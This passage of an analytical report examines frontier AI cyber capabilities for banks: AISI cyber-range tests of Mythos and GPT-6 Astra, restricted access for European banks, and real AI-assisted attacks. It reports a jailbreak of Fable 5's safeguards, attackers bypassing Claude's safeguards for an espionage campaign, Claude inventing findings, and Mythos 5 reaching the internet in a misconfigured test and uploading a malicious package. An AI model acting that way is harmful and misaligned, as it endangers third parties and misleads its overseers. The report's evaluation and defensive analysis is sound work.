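Both papers favour cooperation for this reason. The ECB paper calls for banks, AI developers, cybersecurity companies and regulators to coordinate protection and improve oversight. Aldasoro and colleagues recommend that authorities help defenders get frontier models before attackers do, and that institutions coordinate their searches for flaws in the software they share. Two hundred banks using the same payment program would then not each have to pay to search it, and a flaw that one bank found could be fixed for all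 of them.

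## Claude Mythos and the simulated attack on a company network

The debate about cheap attacks lacks data on how often they succeed, and researchers cannot responsibly collect it by using AI models to attack real banks. They instead test attacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on one of these ranges. Financial authorities have relied on these results since.

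### Anthropic's announcement

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it had not specifically trained to hack. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026), Anthropic's technical account, attributes the model's hacking skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. If that is right, other developers' models will gain similar skills simply by getting better at ordinary programming.

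Anthropic said that in a few weeks the model had identified thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, many of them critical, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest one Carlini and colleagues describe had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years, and OpenBSD's developers have since fixed it. Anthropic ran these searches by giving copies of the model a program's source code on a computer cut off from the internet and asking them to find a vulnerability. Each copy read the code, ran the program to test suspected flaws, and wrote a report.

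The larger change was in exploits. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic had asked Claude Opus 4.6 to turn flaws in the Firefox browser, all since patched, into working exploits. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos, the model produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked Mythos to find and exploit a serious flaw overnight, and had a complete exploit by morning. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026), Cheng, Lucas and colleagues write that they were most worried by the model's ability to combine such pieces into a complete attack. This was one of the main reasons Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected organisations.

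The model did not always succeed. For example, it found a flaw in a program that cloud companies use to keep their customers' systems apart, but could not build a working exploit for it. Its successes also cost more than they can appear to. The run that found the worst OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but Anthropic made a thousand runs, for almost $20,000 in total, without knowing which would find anything. Carlini and colleagues warn that the lower figure "only makes sense with full hindsight".

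### Could outsiders check the claims?

A developer that calls its model too dangerous to release also advertises the model's capability. In *Mythos or mirage*, a commentary on the website of the security consultancy Airbus Protect, Jowers (2026) advised security architects to "look past the marketing" to the operational burdens such a model would bring. In April, outsiders could check few of Anthropic's claims. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that this made some of their claims difficult to verify.

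Anthropic offered two partial remedies. Outside specialists reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. However, Anthropic hired these specialists and sent them the flaws it considered most severe, so the 198 reports may not be typical of the thousands. The company also published digital fingerprints of unreleased documents describing flaws, and promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maker. Anyone can then check that the document matches its fingerprint. A match shows that the document existed when the fingerprint was published, but not how serious the flaw was.

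Software makers have provided better evidence, because they have little reason to promote Mythos and fixing flaws takes time. The sixfold rise in Firefox's security fixes is one example. Martin (2026) reports others in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in November that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a very widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month. Other models and human researchers must have found some of these flaws, but it is still hard to argue that claims about AI's ability to find them are mainly a sales pitch.

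Taking over a company's network is much harder than finding a flaw in one program, and the software makers' patches don't show whether Mythos can do it. Governments wanted independent verification, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*, and AISI received early access to the model. The institute had run cyber tests on AI models since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with earlier models. AISI depended on Anthropic for access, but it designed the tests itself and reported the model's failures along with its successes.

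### "The Last Ones"

The AI Security Institute (AISI) began with simpler tests, which assess individual skills in isolation by having a model retrieve a hidden piece of text. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks. No model had completed any task at that level before April 2025.

To test whether a model could link such skills, AISI built a cyber range called "The Last Ones", which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. The model starts with access to the network and has to find the computers on it, break into some of them, and use stolen login details to move further in. AISI describes the last stage as a full takeover of the network, while *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) says the goal is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. The designers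 deliberately left a vulnerable route for the model to discover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the range.

The model works as an agent with standard security tools and no human guidance. Each run has a budget of 100 million tokens, the amount the BIS paper assumes for a complete attack. That is far more text than fits in the model's context window, so the software running it condenses earlier parts of the run along the way.

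Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of its ten runs. It averaged 22 steps. Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16 in ten runs and never finished. According to the ESRB, models from the end of 2025 completed 34% of the range on average, or about 11 steps, though AISI gave several only five runs with the full budget. Mythos was still improving when it reached the token limit, so a larger budget would probably have raised its score.

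Mythos failed on AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The model got stuck in the ordinary office computers that came before the industrial equipment, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking such equipment.

### Why complete attacks appeared so suddenly

Simple arithmetic connects the moderate improvement from 16 steps to 22 with the apparent breakthrough from no complete attacks to three in ten. Suppose a model has the same chance *p* of getting through each step, the steps are independent, and a run ends at the first failure. The chance of completing all 32 steps is then *p*³².

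| Reliability per step | Chance of completing all 32 steps | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.4% | 8.7 |
| 97% | 37.7% | 20.1 |
| 99% | 72.5% | 27.2 |

A model that is 90% reliable at each step almost never completes the attack. Raising its reliability to 97% makes a complete attack eleven times as likely, and raising it further to 99% nearly doubles the chance. Someone who counted only complete attacks would see very little progress for years and then a great deal within months, even if skill had improved steadily.

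Retries have a similar effect. A weaker model that gets through each step in 70% of tries would complete the whole chain about once in 90,000 runs if it had one try per step. With two tries per step it would finish 5% of the time, with three 42% and with four 77%. These figures assume that every try has the same chance of success, which is too generous if the model keeps repeating the same mistake. They still help explain why larger token budgets improve the results so much, since a model with more tokens can try more things before it has to stop.

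The real steps are probably not equally hard. If they were, Mythos, which averaged 22 steps, should have finished about 46% of its runs, and Opus 4.6, which averaged 16, about 21%. Mythos finished 30% and Opus 4.6 none. Ten runs each are too few to be certain, but the shortfall suggests that a few late steps stopped both models in many of their runs. The completion rate could therefore rise abruptly when a new model can do those steps, but would hardly rise if it improved only at the early ones.

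### What the range left out

AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once given access. The simulated company had no security staff watching for intruders and lacked defensive tools that real companies often have. The model also faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm.

This last omission matters a great deal for an attacker that relies on retries. The model that gets through a step in 70% of tries always finishes eventually on an undefended network if it can retry without limit. If every failed try carries a 5% risk that the defenders notice and lock it out for good, it finishes about half the time, and at a 20% risk it finishes only 7% of the time. These risks are invented, but they show how a bank could defeat most such attacks without making any step harder, provided that its staff notice the failures and act on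 them quickly.

Large banks also tend to put more barriers between an employee's computer and the payment system. "The Last Ones" tested how well a model can follow a long route through a network with no active defenders. AISI said it could not tell whether Mythos could attack well-defended systems.

Other accounts understated or overstated what AISI had found. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reported that the model could not reliably carry out autonomous attacks on hardened networks, but AISI had not tested it on one. In the note that accompanied its July warning, the ESRB called AISI's results "official benchmarks", reprinted the institute's chart and wrote that the latest models could complete all the steps. The models did so only in some of their runs. The note's description of the range also does not mention that it had no active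 defenders, so a reader at a bank could easily mistake the test for one against a network like the bank's own.

Other financial authorities took notice of the April results. According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos AI model triggers global cyber risk review*, Anthropic was expected to brief the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. Some experts quoted there thought that Mythos amplified existing dangers, such as weak passwords and unpatched systems, rather than posing a new kind of threat. By September, the BIS's Financial Stability Institute had published *When machines attack* (2026), which calls frontier models a "game changer" that makes a successful breach materially more likely. The paper also finds that the foundations of good defence are unchanged, but that banks have to carry them out much faster.

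### The scores in May

The AI Security Institute (AISI) soon tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported on 13 May that the newer version completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten runs and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. The increase from three to six completions of "The Last Ones" is weak evidence of progress, because if both versions were equally good, the newer one would still lead by at least that much in nearly one comparison out of five. The first solution of "Cooling Tower" is firmer evidence, since the earlier version had never completed it.

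OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten runs, the same as the first version of Mythos. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's view that the recent gains were not confined to one family of models. GPT-5.5's result also weakens the marketing objection. Anthropic may have had commercial reasons to present Mythos as exceptional, but a competitor's model did about as well on a test neither company designed.

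AISI also estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. For example, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend.

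It is unclear how far they exceeded it, because AISI had run out of difficult tasks. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos completed all six every time. The estimates also depend on how long the tasks take humans, which AISI measured for just over a third of them and experts guessed for the rest. AISI needed a harder test, preferably one with defences.

### Zero Energy

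AISI spent five months building a new range, "Zero Energy", which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the American security firm SpecterOps helped to build it and that the NCSC reviewed its design. The company's office, management and research systems are in separate parts of the network. Administrators use a dedicated computer for sensitive work, and software on the machines automatically looks for signs of an attack. Most importantly, AISI did not plant a way in. The models started without login details and had to gain administrative control of the research systems by a route that the designers did not know existed.

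The institute published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and a technical fault unrelated to the model cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time, although AISI thought it might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

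| Published in 2026 | Cyber range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
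| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Twelve successes in a row are much stronger evidence than three out of ten. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network were 78%, it would have about a 5% chance of such a streak, so the true rate is very likely higher. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote in a post, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

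How the models got in also surprised the institute. They formed theories about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges, where a model could get far with known techniques. Fixing every well-known vulnerability now gives a bank less assurance than it did in May.

GPT-6.2 Astra's typical successful run cost $168 and lasted a little over 15 hours, Constantin reports, while its predecessor's cost $429 and lasted almost 43. Some headlines gave five hours and $50, but those figures are for the fastest of the twelve runs, which could be identified only in hindsight, like the run behind Anthropic's cheap OpenBSD discovery. The BIS paper's estimate for an attempt with Mythos in July was 30 to 60 times $168, though the two calculations may treat token prices differently. Still, the idea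 that a well-defended target forces attackers to spend heavily on a top model held in the summer but looks doubtful by December.

### Would it work against a bank?

Zero Energy addresses some of the objections to "The Last Ones", but not the main one. It had automatic protection but still no security team, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond. AISI's results therefore don't show whether the models could have avoided detection or kept their access for long.

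A mistake in the network's set-up also helped the models by letting them reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones, so they began roughly where an attacker with a foothold would. AISI had switched off one of Windows's built-in security features because it did not work properly in the simulation, and the computers lacked patches released from September onwards. The next version of the range will have one starting point outside the network and one inside, which should show how much the head start mattered.

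Other differences from a real company are harder to interpret, because they gave the models less to search through but also fewer ways in. The simulated network was small and had no cloud services, no real users and no old software, whereas a real bank has many old systems and thousands of employees whom an attacker can deceive. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because better supporting software, a larger budget or a human helper could all improve them. That is a fair description of the models' skill at getting through a network, but they might do worse against a bank whose staff are trying to stop them.

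The goal was also narrow. Gaining administrative control of some research computers would be a serious breach for the company and would let an intruder steal secrets, but it would fall far short of a systemic crisis. Neither range included payment systems, backups or a recovery team.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reports that a leading model carried out every stage of an attack against a real network. Booz Allen sells cyber services, so the marketing objection applies to it as much as to Anthropic. During security tests over the summer, models from several developers reached real systems, but mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but none exploited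 a new weakness (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). So far, criminals seem to be using AI for familiar break-ins and have not publicly matched the original research that the Astra models did on Zero Energy.

One likely reason is that they cannot easily get the models as AISI tested them. AISI tested the OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so that the models would not refuse to help with an attack. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level on its scale, in its system card of 17 November, a document about the model's abilities and risks. AISI agreed that the results supported this rating, particularly because the model could devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from a general instruction. The public version has tighter safeguards, and OpenAI offers a more permissive version only to approved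 security users, whom it continues to monitor.

AISI has so far run Zero Energy only on OpenAI's models, so no comparable result exists for Anthropic's, though AISI plans to test other developers' models too. On the day AISI published its results, the NCSC called the advance *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability* (NCSC, 2026) and said it changed the calculation of risk for every organisation. For a bank, much now depends on whether its defenders can use models this capable before attackers find a way to use them without the safeguards.

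## Restricted models and the exclusion of European banks

Since spring 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have given their strongest cyber models only to organisations they select. Few of the first organisations selected were European, and in June the US government briefly barred all foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models. Access has since become easier, but a euro area bank still needs an American company's approval to use the models' full capabilities.

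### The first organisations

On the day it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic began a controlled-access programme, Project Glasswing, to give defenders "a head start". Nolan (2026) reported that the company feared the model would make large-scale AI-driven attacks more likely that year. The eleven launch partners were American technology and security companies, the Linux Foundation and one bank, JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

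OpenAI's equivalent is called Daybreak. According to the ESRB, both companies first admitted mainly US institutions, then some from a few other countries, and only later any from the EU.

Several large US banks soon had access to Mythos. A source told Azhar, Dastin and Rosemain of Reuters that Bank of America had been in Glasswing from the start. Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Citigroup reportedly had access too, according to Starling Insights' *Banks Scramble to Access Mythos AI* (2026), while senior bankers and regulators in Europe knew of no European institution that did. People familiar with the plans told Reuters that European banks might get the model within days or weeks. In early July, the Cyprus Mail reported that euro area banks were still excluded.

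Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, wanted every institution to have access to Mythos, to keep competition fair and prevent misuse. Some European bankers were less concerned about the restrictions. Christian Sewing, the chief executive of Deutsche Bank, said that everyone was trying to get access but that it was right to limit it for now, according to techpartner.news' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*.

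On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more participants in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a major attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people. Two days later Euroclear, a Belgian company that settles securities trades, confirmed that it was getting access, as Nieuws.nl's *Euroclear krijgt toegang tot AI-model Mythos van Anthropic* (2026) reports. Euroclear was a sensible choice by that measure because many banks and funds depend on it. A medium-sized bank would struggle to qualify, whether in Europe or the United States.

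### Eighteen days of export controls

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5, for Glasswing partners, had fewer safeguards, while Fable 5, for the general public, had safeguards that blocked most cybersecurity work. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone.

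A rule based on nationality would have been awkward for both American and European banks. An American bank could not have let its French engineers use Mythos 5, even in New York. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised companies to consider whether they needed to check their AI users' nationality.

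The government cited national security, but its letter gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The company later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a "jailbreak", a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a clear legal process based on technical facts.

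The order was also an odd response to a jailbreak, because American criminals could use the same technique as foreign ones. It makes more sense if officials mainly wanted to keep the models from foreign states. Fortune (2026) reported that when the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. This suggests that the government's concern went beyond a single flaw in Anthropic's model.

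The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations on 26 June, about 100 of them according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless requests more often. The company promised US officials earlier access to important new models, prompt warnings of serious jailbreaks and computing capacity for their research.

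However, foreign Glasswing partners did not regain access to Mythos 5 on 30 June. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government to expand access to the remaining American and international partners. The ESRB's July note describes Glasswing as "effectively halted" because of the export controls, but these had ended before the note came out. The note was still right that a European partner could not count on using the newest model.

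### What euro area banks can use in December 2026

Banks, like the general public, can use Fable, but it is a poor substitute for Mythos in security work. Its filters block requests that clearly concern cybersecurity, such as looking for vulnerabilities, even if the purpose may be defensive. A bank's security team would therefore be unable to use the model for the work where it would help most.

A bank's security team can apply for access to the current restricted model through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says the model is available to vetted organisations and mentions no limit by country. OpenAI similarly offers approved security users a more permissive version of GPT-6.2 Astra. The export controls no longer prevent access, but it is unclear how many euro area banks, if any, have obtained Mythos.

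A bank that can't get Mythos might do nearly as well with permission to use Claude Opus 5.5 without its usual safeguards. Opus 5.5 is otherwise a public model, and the same programme covers its use without safeguards. In Anthropic's tests of how well models rediscover known vulnerabilities, Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 81.3%, compared with 89.6% for Mythos 5.2 and 78.3% for the previous version, Mythos 5.1.

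### What exclusion costs a bank

A bank would have the model search its source code for vulnerabilities on an isolated computer, much as Anthropic did with OpenBSD. Its engineers would check the model's reports, and the model can help them write patches, which they would test before installing. The model can also check new programs before the bank uses them, mount practice attacks, and help replace old code that is hard to secure.

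The isolation matters because the model can cause damage by itself. During a misconfigured test, Mythos 5 reached the open internet and uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

Price is unlikely to stop a large bank from using Mythos 5.2. If the bank's own programs contained 50 million lines of code, at ten tokens a line, the model could read them all once for $4,000, at $8 per million tokens. Tokens it writes cost $40 per million. If it had to process a hundred times as much text to investigate possible flaws, the bill would be between $400,000 and $2 million, depending on how much of that text it wrote. The engineers' time to check and patch the flaws would probably cost more. By June, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and Anthropic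 considered checking, disclosing and patching them a bigger bottleneck than finding them.

How much exclusion harms a bank depends on who wrote its software. If the maker of a payment program used by two hundred banks has access to Mythos, it can find a flaw and send the patch to all of them, including those without access. But each bank may have written its own code to connect that program to its customer accounts. Neither the maker nor other banks can search that code, so an excluded bank has to rely on its own specialists and weaker models, and may leave flaws undetected.

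In May, large US banks were already rushing to fix scores of weaknesses that Mythos had flagged, according to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal (2026). Frank Elderson, vice chair of the ECB's supervisory arm, said that month that lack of access was "not an excuse for inaction" and made it more urgent for euro area banks to act. He was right that banks can replace unsupported systems and install existing patches without a frontier model, but a bank without access still cannot find flaws in its own code that only a better model would detect.

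Banks that gain access to Mythos may also face a confidentiality risk. Anthropic normally keeps users' prompts and the model's answers for 30 days to monitor for misuse, so a bank could leave a detailed record of its weaknesses with an outside company. Anthropic plans a system that would monitor data stored by the customer instead. Until it is ready, only some customers with an existing agreement can avoid the 30-day storage.

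### How useful the head start is

The developers' case for restricting access is strongest when the alternative is open release. If everyone got the model on the same day, attackers could exploit the vulnerabilities it found before defenders had finished patching them. In June Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong and precise enough to make Mythos-level cyber skills generally available. Fable 5, which Anthropic released a week later, is consistent with that statement because its safeguards block those skills.

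Restriction can therefore give organisations extra time, but only if they get access early. Chinese models took about four months to match Mythos on simpler tests. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within six to 12 months, or at least eight months after the April announcement. The table subtracts each organisation's wait for access from both the four-month and eight-month periods.

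| Organisation | Access to a Mythos model | Time left of four months | Time left of eight months |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorganChase | April | 4 months | 8 months |
| Euroclear | Early June | About 2 months | About 6 months |
| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | September | None | About 3 months |

These figures are generous because a bank also needs time to repair what the model finds. If repairs take three months, even Euroclear's two months would be too short to finish before the simpler skills had spread. The longer estimate fits the difficult attacks better, and if it is right, starting late is still worthwhile.

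The danger of open release is a weaker reason to exclude a bank. Each new bank adds some risk that an employee will misuse the model or an intruder will steal a login, but Anthropic can monitor the bank's use and close its account if necessary. Vetting takes staff and time, which may justify admitting banks in stages. Giving priority to critical infrastructure is also reasonable, but it explains the exclusion of a small savings bank better than the exclusion of one of the euro area's largest banks.

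Glasswing's success may also create a new risk for excluded banks, because every patch a partner releases gives attackers a clue to the flaw it repairs. Banks without the model get the patches too, but they may have to install many more of them with less help testing them. Restricting the model protects these banks only if they also get enough warning and practical help to keep up.

### Dependence and pressure

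The ESRB thinks dependence on foreign developers could outlast the dispute over any one model. It counts Mistral, in France, as the only prominent developer based in the EU. Other leading companies are in the United States and China, whose governments could restrict their best models for security or trade reasons. The ESRB compares such restrictions with past controls on encryption and current controls on advanced semiconductors and rare earths, and warns that a government could use access as a tool of coercion.

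The June order shows that such a cut-off can take effect within hours, but not that Washington was trying to put pressure on Europe. The order applied to all foreigners, gave a security reason, and in practice shut out American users as well. Whatever the government's motive, a bank that had built its defences around Mythos 5 would have lost the model overnight.

Access therefore solves only part of the problem and can increase dependence. A bank that uses a foreign model to monitor its network every day has more to lose from a suspension than one that never had the model. Michael Theurer, a board member of Germany's central bank, worried that companies without the technology might come to depend on state assistance, according to it-daily's *Banks worried*. The ESRB adds that investors could lose confidence in an EU financial system with persistently weaker cyber defences, making it more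 expensive for European institutions to raise money. That is plausible if the gap lasts, but a delay of a few months would probably not have this effect.

### The European answers

European officials first tried to get access for a public agency, ENISA. Anthropic offered it access around the beginning of June, but the agency wasn't testing Mythos 5 until September. Some of the delay was on the European side. *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* cites a source who told Agence Europe that the EU still had to set up a framework for secure access. OpenAI gave ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of the model's release.

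The European Commission may have gained some bargaining power in August, when it became able to enforce the AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models. A spokesperson had said beforehand that the Commission would use these powers to get access to Mythos if necessary, the privacy association IAPP reported. The Commission has not said whether this made a difference. When ENISA did gain access, it did not get the newest version, Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

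These powers let officials examine a model but do not entitle a bank to use it. DORA, the EU's law on IT risk in finance, does not do so either. ActuIA's *AI & Banks* points out that DORA provides for threat-led penetration tests without requiring supervisors to supply the tools. A supervisor can therefore order a bank to find its weaknesses without being able to give it the best model for doing so.

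Pooled access would help more directly. The ESRB suggests extending existing industry initiatives to the use of frontier models, so that institutions could respond together. For example, several banks could set up a joint team, have the developer vet it once, and let it search each bank's software in turn. Small banks would gain most, because they would share the fixed cost of specialists and licences. But the team would be a very attractive target for attackers, because it would know the weaknesses of many banks. Banks would need to keep their code and results separate, and the pool would be useless if the developer or its government withdrew the model.

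US banks can share their findings without European banks getting access to the model. At a meeting with banks in late May, Elderson wanted US institutions to tell their European counterparts what they had learned from testing, according to Yellow's *ECB Summons 111 Eurozone Banks Over Claude Mythos Cyber Risks*. A US bank could explain how it sorts thousands of reports or which kinds of mistakes the model finds most often. It would be much more reluctant to describe unpatched flaws, and flaws in its own programs would be of little relevance to a bank that uses different programs. For flaws in shared software, it is usually safest to tell the maker first and other users once a patch is ready.

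BNP Paribas and several other European institutions are helping Mistral develop its own cyber model, as Creative Collaboration's *BNP Paribas works with Mistral on a European answer to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. Mistral would have to catch up with competitors that are still improving, and the ECB study found that European models had improved more slowly than American and Chinese ones. Specialisation might help, since Anthropic did not train Mythos specifically for hacking, and the ESRB thinks models trained to audit software could be even better at it. Even a somewhat weaker model would be useful if banks could run it on their own computers, because it would keep working during another export ban and they could search their most sensitive code without sending it to anyone.

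## Recorded attacks in which AI did much of the work

In the cases that companies and investigators have made public, attackers mostly used AI models that anyone could pay for and hacking software that anyone could download. With these tools, and without the restricted models, they got into several large organisations in 2025 and several banks in 2026.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its AI programming tool, to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic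 confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. The victims included technology companies and government agencies, but Anthropic does not say whether the group got into any financial institution.

The human attackers chose the targets, and Claude did most of the remaining work. It looked for vulnerabilities, wrote and tested exploits, collected login details and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. The attackers bypassed the model's safeguards for long enough to run the campaign.

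Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. The operators made a few decisions, such as whether to move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting one, and which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. But the percentage measures effort, and a two-minute decision can matter more than the hours of work around it. The main gain for the attackers was that a few people could work on many targets at once. They also needed little special software because they relied overwhelmingly on standard, free security tools.

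Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting login details that did not work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. This is probably a smaller obstacle in hacking than in most other work, because a computer rejects a false password immediately.

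If "a handful" means four to six, the group got into 13–20% of its targets. That is one of the few success rates available from real attacks, but it comes from a well-funded group that picked its targets and used a 2025 model. It is weak evidence of how often a criminal with a cheap model would succeed.

### What others could check

Anthropic's report did not name the victims or list technical traces, such as the attackers' server addresses, that other companies could have searched for in their own networks. According to AI CERTs, a certification company, some researchers urged caution because there had been little independent validation. Anthropic had good reason to withhold the names, but it could have published some traces without identifying the victims.

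Anthropic wrote in its report that it had notified the affected organisations, where appropriate, and shared information with the authorities and industry partners, so some outsiders could check its account. It also disclosed that its safeguards had failed and that its model had made things up, which a purely promotional report would probably have left out. However, the 80–90% figure still depends on the company's own reading of its records, mainly the number and speed of the requests.

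Anthropic disclosed more detail a year later, when its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named some attackers' malware, aliases and web domains. One case is a Russian espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, mostly government and defence bodies in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Microsoft had already described one of the campaign's methods in July, so a second company had seen part of the attack, but this does not confirm what AI contributed. A social media user quoted in The National (2026) still objected to the new report, saying that Anthropic's statements "cannot be verified".

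### The South Korean banks

The best-documented AI-assisted attack on banks came to light on 30 September 2026. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the attack exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more financial institutions. The data included names, phone numbers, incomes and borrowing histories.

The damage varied greatly from bank to bank. Shinhan Bank reported about 25,000 affected customers, KB Kookmin Bank 119 and Hana Bank 89, according to *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026). More than three in five of the people affected were therefore customers of other firms. The differences may reflect which systems the attacker happened to reach as much as how well each bank defended itself.

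Investigators know an unusual amount about the tools because the attacker carelessly left folders of AI session histories and settings on servers where anyone could open them. Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026), citing the news site BleepingComputer, reports that the American security company CrowdStrike found the servers. The targets in the files overlapped with the banks in the news, so investigators could confidently link the files to those attacks.

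The attacker's main tool was ARTEX, a Chinese program that searches for weaknesses and tries to exploit them largely on its own. Companies also use such programs to test their own defences. ARTEX ran mainly on a model from DeepSeek, whose models are among the cheapest in the BIS estimate of attack costs. The attacker also used Claude Code, which can run other developers' models, and at least some of those sessions used models from Zhipu AI and Elon Musk's AI company. Headlines about "Claude agents" therefore do not establish that Claude itself took part.

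This case supports one part of the ECB study's argument, because a cheap model helped someone get into several large banks and restricting Mythos could not have prevented it. The success rate is still unknown, because nobody has published how many banks the attacker tried or how many attempts failed.

The attacker's identity is less clear. CrowdStrike believes the hacker probably speaks Chinese, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). The police, who put 28 investigators on the case, did not know whether they were looking for one person or a group. They had 33 internet addresses linked to at least 12 countries, but attackers often route their traffic through other people's computers. The motive is also disputed. Lee's *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike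 considers the suspect financially motivated, whereas Bot Mutiny reports that the files showed no specific plan to make money.

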